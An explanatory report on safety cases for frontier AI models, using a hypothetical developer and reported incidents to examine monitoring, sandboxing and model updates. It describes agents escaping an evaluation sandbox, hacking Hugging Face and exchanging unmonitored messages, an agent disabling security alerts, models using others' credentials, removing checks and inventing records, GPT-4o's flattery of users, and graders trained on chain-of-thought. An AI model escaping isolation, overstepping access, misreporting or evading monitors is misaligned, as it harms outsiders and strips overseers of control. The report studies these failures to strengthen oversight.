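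OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out. A safety case should rate such an action by the damage it could have done, since the next command might not time out.

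### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment it believed was isolated. Agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

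Assessing each agent separately would probably not have revealed this danger. Clymer and colleagues had proposed estimating how many illicit messages copies of a model could exchange before the developer noticed, and in this incident they exchanged tens of thousands. The test itself was also dangerous, since OpenAI ran it to measure its models' hacking skill and it harmed an outside company.

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every other use of models with tools. Evaluations fit neither priority category, so they could easily be missed even when they used the same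 models.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded attack with its new monitoring system in place. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying this attack, and a new attack might look different.

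Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit, spent only six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than any account of why the agents in the incident acted as they did.

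### Tests that involved another firm

Anthropic's Claude breached three companies after escaping from tests, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models were involved, one of them internal, and that the misconfigured tests dated to April. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident.

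ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to the outlet's report that misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic came from one testing firm, Irregular. If so, each developer could have assessed its own models without realising that one supplier's mistake could affect all three companies.

Suppose Aldermoor hires a firm to test Alder's hacking ability on a simulated company network. Aldermoor expects the firm to disconnect the network from the internet, while the firm expects Aldermoor to have trained Alder not to attack real companies. But Alder has orders to attack everything it finds, and if the network is still connected by mistake, it may treat a real company as part of the exercise. A contract like Birchline's could require the firm to show before every run that nothing inside the network can reach the outside, and give Aldermoor the power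 to stop the test.

The outsiders affected may be members of the public. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed the Hugging Face breach. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the state's lawsuit also alleges the company's agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. Patients whose records are in such databases cannot review the safety case for a test they don't know about.

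### Failures in training and internal use

On September 20, a research model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network configuration to get limited internet access. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's account.

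This incident is better evidence for the new monitoring than the replay is, because the company did not know in advance what the model would do. The isolation also failed again, after two months of work to strengthen it. A safety case that relied on isolation alone would have been wrong in both July and September, while one that relied on both isolation and monitoring would still have had the monitoring in September.

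The monitoring layer can fail too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an incident in which an OpenAI employee told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled the security alerts. It may not have been trying to hide anything.

The agent had permission to alter the monitor's alerts, so the two were not independent, even though a diagram of a safety case would show the monitor outside the agent. If Aldermoor relies on monitoring to argue for internal use, it has to put the alerts inside the system boundary and show that Alder cannot turn them off, even when a user seems to ask it to.

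### How OpenAI moved its boundaries

OpenAI first extended its monitoring. By August 18, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, its most capable released model at the time. For Astra, the more dangerous model, it required monitoring of all use with tools. Monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored, so the wider boundary requires significantly more computing.

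The Indian Express reported that the September guidelines, which came next, were limited to reinforcement learning. Training is a sensible place to start because a run has a beginning, a responsible team and detailed records, which make it easier to assess than open-ended use. 卜 reports that OpenAI wants a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A run should also pause automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time.

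Some of these rules cover more than the safety case does. OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal deployment. After a serious incident, it wants investigators to look for the cause, inform affected outsiders quickly and publish their findings. If an agent damages a customer's data during internal use, these records could help explain why, but the guidelines would not have required anyone to argue beforehand that the use was safe.

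In November, OpenAI described a more complete arrangement with three stages:

- In research, the company trains, tests and uses models inside sandboxes. It relies heavily on isolation because it cannot yet trust the models to behave, and it thinks frontier training should have no live internet access.
- In internal deployment, employees use a model for practical work. The model can have access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training, technical controls and monitoring.
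- In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access.

A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" also review the decision, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but this wording doesn't specify when it would. The company has also built a control that stops research models producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own.

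Every OpenAI incident in the table falls under one of the three stages. In July, an evaluation could count as neither a training run nor a deployment, but now it belongs to the research stage. It is harder to judge from outside whether the reviews are demanding enough.

### Assessors inside the company

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to let independent assessors work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors. The table draws on reports of the assessors' terms by thezvi and Mother Jones.

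| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of the alignment tests that follow training | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
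| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's assessment is the most useful for finding gaps between stages, because it follows one threat through all the work before release. Its six assessors will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert the company's control, whether hard tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If they find no sign that training encouraged subversion but do find it in internal use, a review of training alone would have missed the problem.

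METR will choose its own priorities within a single training run. It may find failures there that OpenAI's tests missed, but its findings will not cover an agent that an employee uses to edit code. OpenAI hopes to arrange a broader assessment of its monitors with METR, but they have not yet agreed on the scope.

All four assessments depend on what OpenAI lets the assessors see. In October, METR said that people running independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired say that the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but thezvi, who welcomes the assessments, also thinks the access falls well short of what Altman promised. He points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

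The terms do give the assessors some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, however, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is free to disclose where OpenAI declined to confirm something, and those disclosures are worth looking for in the final report.

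### What still falls between the stages

A model can pass one review on evidence that has little bearing on the next stage. Suppose Alder spends three months in a sandbox and never sends data to an outsider. On its first day of internal deployment, it gets access to Slack, Aldermoor's code and the internet. Alder had none of these in the sandbox, so Aldermoor has not learned how it behaves with them. The reviewers of internal deployment need to know which earlier results depended on the sandbox, just as railway engineers need to know a supplier's application conditions.

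Stages can also overlap. OpenAI's long-running model published its contest result during an evaluation, while staff were also using the model for their work. Two models at different stages can affect each other. If Alder works as a coding assistant, it might edit the sandbox that will hold Alder 1.1 during training. A mistake Alder makes in internal deployment then becomes a danger in Alder 1.1's research stage. The team that reviews Alder will probably look for damage to current systems, and the team that reviews Alder 1.1 may assume the sandbox is sound. Aldermoor should make one person responsible for the sandbox and give that person authority over both teams.

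Outside testing firms don't fit well into any of OpenAI's three stages, because their staff are not OpenAI employees doing practical work and their computers may not be part of OpenAI's research environment. Monitoring is also incomplete, since OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools, but only in most deployment settings overall.

A trigger based on the model's capability could avoid some arguments about stages. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards that would require companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This duty would apply even if the company never planned to sell the model.

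Capability is hard to measure. OpenAI prefers to base the levels on a combination of other tests and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. They would also miss improvements from a better scaffold, because perplexity is a property of the model alone. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from the company's internal code.

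### Why the number of incidents is not a rate

California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. According to CBS News, the company also allegedly missed or ignored signs of agents escaping before the July attack. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

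Even if the figure of 80 is correct, we can't work out how likely a test is to go wrong without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. If it ran 8,000 in that time, it lost control in one out of 100, but if it ran 80 million, it lost control in one out of a million. The incidents also differ too much for a simple count, since breaking into another company is more harmful than publishing a contest entry.

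Comparing companies is no easier, because each decides what to look for and most of what to disclose. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents, detects 18 and publishes them all. Another has 100, detects 10 and publishes five. The first appears to have more than three times as many incidents as the second, although it has a fifth as many. A lawsuit that relied on published incidents would also give other developers a reason to publish fewer. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August, which made later incidents more likely to be detected, so a rise in reports after that date would not prove that its models had become worse.

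A wider safety case might not have prevented the July attack either. If OpenAI had written one in June that covered evaluations, it would probably have cited the isolated test environment as a safeguard, and a reviewer who accepted this would have approved the test. The wider case would have helped only if someone had tried to break the isolation with agents as persistent and numerous as those in the real evaluation. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack its research environment continually. A wider boundary would have given someone a reason to do this earlier, but it is unclear whether they would have done it well.

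### OpenAI's argument for limited use

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should also let a few people use the model under close monitoring and be ready to stop. Its experience with its long-running model supports the argument, because staff discovered failures that the existing tests had missed while few people had access. For instance, the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and OpenAI then trained it to remember them better. The company says that tests based on the real failures led to safer behaviour when it restored access, and that it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks since.

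Its later research also found that models that often reason about what a test is looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. A test may therefore be good for judging which of two models is safer but poor for estimating how often either will misbehave, and a safety case usually requires that estimate.

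Evidence from real use also has limits. OpenAI notes that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's, that monitors miss things, and that rare failures can take a long time to appear. Suppose 50 of Aldermoor's engineers each give Alder 20 long tasks, and Alder does something dangerous in 1 task out of 5,000. The chance that it does nothing dangerous in those 1,000 tasks is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%. If customers later give Alder a million such tasks, Aldermoor should expect it to do something dangerous in about 200 of them.

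OpenAI uses other AI agents as auditors to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. The auditors repeatedly change a model's tasks and surroundings to find ways of making it misbehave. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records without telling the user. Aldermoor could run a similar search before its engineers start work, and use the results to decide which tools the engineers may give Alder.

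The engineers' limited use would still need its own safety argument, because people outside Aldermoor would bear some of the risk. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Before Aldermoor gives even 50 engineers access, it should be able to say what Alder can reach, who can stop it, and how much harm it could do to outsiders before they stop it.

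## Safety cases after a model is updated or replaced

By the time Aldermoor finishes its safety case for Alder 1.0, it is already training Alder 1.1. The company has to decide how much of the old case applies to the new version. It faces a similar but smaller decision whenever an engineer edits Alder's instructions or someone finds a new jailbreak.

### When a new version is still the assessed system

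Aldermoor could record a checksum for the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number in the file. A checksum shows which weights customers are using, but it is a poor test of whether the safety case still applies. Aldermoor might retrain Alder to fix its spelling, which would change the checksum without affecting any claim in the case. It might also give Alder a web browser, which could affect the case's claims but would leave the weights, and therefore the checksum, unchanged.

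Buhl and colleagues ask developers to write down the scope of a safety case, which suggests a better test for later versions. A later version still counts as the assessed system if the safety case covers every change and all of the case's assumptions still hold.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Aldermoor trains Alder on more code | Tests of its capabilities and refusals |
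| System prompt (standing instructions) | An engineer tells Alder to be more encouraging | Tests of how it responds to people in distress |
| Safeguards | A faster filter covers fewer languages | The share of dangerous requests the filter blocks |
| Tools | Alder gets a browser | Tests of what it can reach |
| Users | Aldermoor opens free accounts | The forecast of how many people will attempt misuse |
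| Attackers' knowledge | Somebody publishes a jailbreak | The claim that trick prompts do not defeat the filter |

Aldermoor can log changes to the weights, instructions, safeguards and tools because its own staff make them. It has to search outside the company for new jailbreaks, since the people who find them may not report them. Lee and colleagues include data refreshes among the changes that invalidate old evidence, so Alder may need new tests even when a customer only updates the documents it consults.

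### How the GPT-4o update passed review

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness by May 2025. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model. The April changes affected how the model used memory, recent data and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, the training score that had discouraged sycophancy.

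OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. Its behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it trusted the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A safety case limited to the severe harms in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would probably have missed the sycophancy too.

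OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. Within a week, "GPT-4o" referred to three configurations: the older model, the updated model, and the updated model with different instructions. Anyone citing a test of GPT-4o from that week would need to specify which configuration was tested.

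The company has since concluded that no launch is "small", added sycophancy tests to its launch process, and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### GPT-4.1 and instructions written for another model

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report that had accompanied its earlier fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. When asked why, a spokesperson cited the Preparedness Framework's rule on which updates it covers and a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's frontier. In effect, OpenAI did not treat GPT-4.1 as a frontier model.

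That may have been correct for severe harm. But customers who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 also needed to know whether their own safeguards would still work. SplxAI, a company that sells AI security testing, built a financial adviser chatbot whose instructions contained 11 security rules. It tested both models with the same instructions in more than 1,000 simulated cases. It reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse.

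OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 would need more explicit instructions. SplxAI found that adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the old instructions did not help and sometimes made the results worse. Writing new instructions from scratch improved the results but took four to five hours. A firm without security specialists would probably reuse its old instructions, much as the Ariane 5 programme reused a navigation unit that had worked on another rocket.

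SplxAI benefits commercially from such findings, and it tested one invented chatbot. A threefold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. The test still gives a good reason to assess a model and its instructions together. If Aldermoor replaces Alder 1.0 with Alder 1.1, it should tell Birchline which assumptions of use have changed. Birchline should then repeat its own checks, even if Alder 1.1 did well on Aldermoor's checks.

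Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people can disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but he said OpenAI should have been clearer about backing away from an earlier commitment to test them.

### One training mistake in several models

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors can check this reasoning for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. Developers try not to score the reasoning during training, because scoring it could remove the warning signs while leaving the harmful behaviour in place.

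In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule while training several recent models. During some of the reinforcement learning, the AI graders that scored the models' attempts could also read the models' reasoning. OpenAI found this by running a newly built automatic detector on records of earlier training.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed OpenAI's evidence that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training did little damage. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found this measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

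The reviewer, from an AI safety research organisation that had seen a draft of the disclosure, mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the mistake had caused. It could not rule out a small, selective effect, such as a grader that gave lower scores only when a model mentioned wanting power. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of those, the share of all attempts involved would be:

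0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 15 in a million

The review gives ten times this figure, apparently because of a multiplication error. But if the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, even the corrected share would be about 150 million tokens. The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the models had learned to leave out such warning signs.

Suppose Aldermoor's safety cases for Alder 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 all rely on monitors that read Alder's reasoning. If the same faulty grader was used to train all three versions, all three cases lose some of their support when Aldermoor finds out. A fourth version could be affected even if the grader was not used to train it. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and if Aldermoor does the same, the fourth version may inherit reasoning that is unreliable for monitoring.

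Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for its models Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the company's risk report did not depend much on whether monitors could rely on the models' reasoning. The mistake therefore did less damage to that report than it would have to a case based on monitoring. Aldermoor could limit such damage by listing each shared assumption once, with every version that relies on it. If an assumption then failed, Aldermoor would at least know which cases to reopen.

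### Margins for later improvements

As well as a year of better scaffolds, the margin, or buffer, in the sample case from Buhl and colleagues allows for extra training of "over 10%" of the pretraining computation, which does not set an upper limit. A developer needs one, so assume that the limit is 10%. For the model in their example, this is:

0.1 × 10²⁶ = 10²⁵ operations

For Alder, which took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the limit is 3 × 10²⁴. Aldermoor has to count all training since the last full safety case. If Alder 1.1 uses 1 × 10²⁴ operations, Alder 1.2 another 1.5 × 10²⁴ and Alder 1.3 another 1 × 10²⁴, each update is well within the limit. Together they use 3.5 × 10²⁴, so Alder 1.3 needs a new safety case.

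Time and computation are only proxies for what Alder can do. Suppose that, on the hacking test where Alder scored 20% against a limit of 50%, Aldermoor forecasts that a year of better scaffolds will add 12 points and extra training will add 8. That would bring the score to 40%, leaving 10 points in case the forecast is wrong. If a customer's scaffold raises the score to 40% in the fifth month, the forecast growth is used up seven months early, however little extra training Aldermoor has done.

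A buffer suits an inability argument because that argument depends on the model's capability. It would have done little for the GPT-4o update, because the problem came from what the training rewarded rather than how much training OpenAI did.

### Linking claims to live measurements

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps connected to measurements of the running system. Cârlan and colleagues proposed the method for frontier AI in 2024 and demonstrated it on a safety case about hacking risk. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, developers attach "Safety Performance Indicators" to the claims in the case and revise the case, partly automatically, as the system changes.

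Aldermoor might choose these indicators:

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger and response |
|---|---|---|
| Alder cannot break into a well-defended network | Its monthly hacking score with the best available scaffold | At 40%, Aldermoor prepares a new case |
| The filter blocks requests for help with hacking | The share of 1,000 planted requests that it blocks each day | Below 98%, Aldermoor stops opening new accounts until it finds the cause |
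| Monitors can trust Alder's written reasoning | A scan of every training run for graders that can read the reasoning | After any discovery, Aldermoor reopens the case for every version that relies on the claim |

The triggers are useful mainly because Aldermoor sets them in advance. Otherwise, a manager who sees a 97% block rate just before a launch would have an obvious reason to call it good enough.

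Indicators track only the claims that someone thought to include. OpenAI had plenty of measurements in April 2025, but none covered sycophancy, and trial users' ratings were favourable partly because people can like flattery. Automation doesn't solve this problem, because software can update the evidence for a claim every hour without detecting that the argument lacks a claim it needs.

### Expiry dates

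Safety cases also need an expiry date, in case no trigger occurs. Buhl and colleagues give two years as an example. At GPT-4o's pace of about five major updates a year, a two-year case would have to cover about ten versions.

Some companies set shorter intervals. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. By July 2026 the company was using version 3.4 of the policy (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). A developer that reported every six months and updated its model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o would release two or three versions between reports.

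Buhl and colleagues allow for reviews at regular intervals, after events such as a new jailbreak or a significant enhancement, or both. Aldermoor needs both, because scheduled reviews would not have helped during the four days between the start of the GPT-4o rollout and the decision to reverse it, and event-triggered reviews don't happen if nobody notices the event.

### What reuse saves

Writing a full safety case for every version would take a long time. The RobotCorp team spent 12 weeks on an outline, while GPT-4o received a major update about every ten weeks. At those speeds, one team would still be writing about one version when the next came out. Slowing releases is reasonable when a model is close to a dangerous threshold, but it would be hard to justify for an update that only corrects Alder's spelling.

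Delaying a fix can also cause harm. If OpenAI had needed a full safety case before it changed GPT-4o's instructions, users would have had the sycophantic version for longer. Aldermoor should be free to restore a previously assessed version immediately, or to make an emergency fix and review it afterwards.

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards. It also expects frequent releases to require automated tests, with deeper investigations from time to time to check that those tests still work. According to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the company kept largely the same safeguards as for GPT-5 and repeated its standard safety tests on the new models.

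OpenAI treated GPT-5.1 as High for biological and chemical risk, as it had GPT-5. Reusing the earlier rating is cautious, because overestimating the risk leads at worst to unnecessary safeguards. But it assumes that the new model has not become Critical and that the old safeguards work as well on it. For hacking and AI self-improvement, OpenAI relied on tests of near-final versions, which cannot measure the effect of any later training.

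A developer can also reuse evidence about its users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* uses the kinds of conversation people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs will comply with the harassment policy (about 466 violations per million), before counting other safeguards. The estimate depends on people asking the new model for the same things, which is less likely if it can do things the old one couldn't.

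### Drift across many small updates

The result of a comparison depends on which older version the developer chooses. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5's chat model on all of OpenAI's main content tests. It did slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violent content, mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI published both comparisons. If it had published only the first, readers would have seen an improvement on every test.

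Small declines in safety can also look like chance. Suppose Alder gives harmful replies to 2% of test prompts, and each update raises the true rate by half a percentage point. Aldermoor tests every version on 1,000 fresh prompts. The difference between the first two versions' measured rates has a standard error (a measure of how much it varies by chance) of about 0.7 points, so a rise of half a point is easy to dismiss. After six updates, the true rate is 5%, which is 3 points higher than the original. The standard error of that comparison is about 0.8 points, so chance would very rarely produce a rise that large.

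As with the nightly training runs, comparing each update with the last fully assessed version reveals the drift. Aldermoor could also use more prompts, but it would need about 7,000 per version for a half-point rise to equal two standard errors.

### Evidence that would justify reuse

Before applying the old safety case to Alder 1.1, Aldermoor should have:

1. a complete list of changes since the last full case, including changes to the training data and reward signals;
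2. for each claim in the case, either a reason why none of the changes could affect it or a new test;
3. test results for the finished model with all the changes combined and the real safeguards in place;
4. a comparison with the last fully assessed version;
5. a report from skilled testers who have explored the model without a script and can delay the launch if something seems wrong.

Unscripted testing is the hardest part of a review to keep up under commercial pressure, because it often yields only an impression. But in April 2025, it was the only part of OpenAI's review that hinted at the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update.

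Aldermoor goes through the claims one at a time. It can reuse its argument that outsiders cannot steal the weights, since Alder 1.1 sits on the same servers with the same security. It can retest the filter in an afternoon. It has to redo the hacking tests with the best available scaffolds, because Alder 1.1 is better at programming, which may also make it better at hacking. Suppose Alder 1.1 scores 44%. That is below the 50% limit but above the 40% at which the buffer runs out, so Aldermoor must write a new case before releasing it.

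After the release, Aldermoor has to keep monitoring the indicators for Alder 1.0 until the last customer has moved off it, because attackers will continue to learn about the old version after Aldermoor stops improving it.
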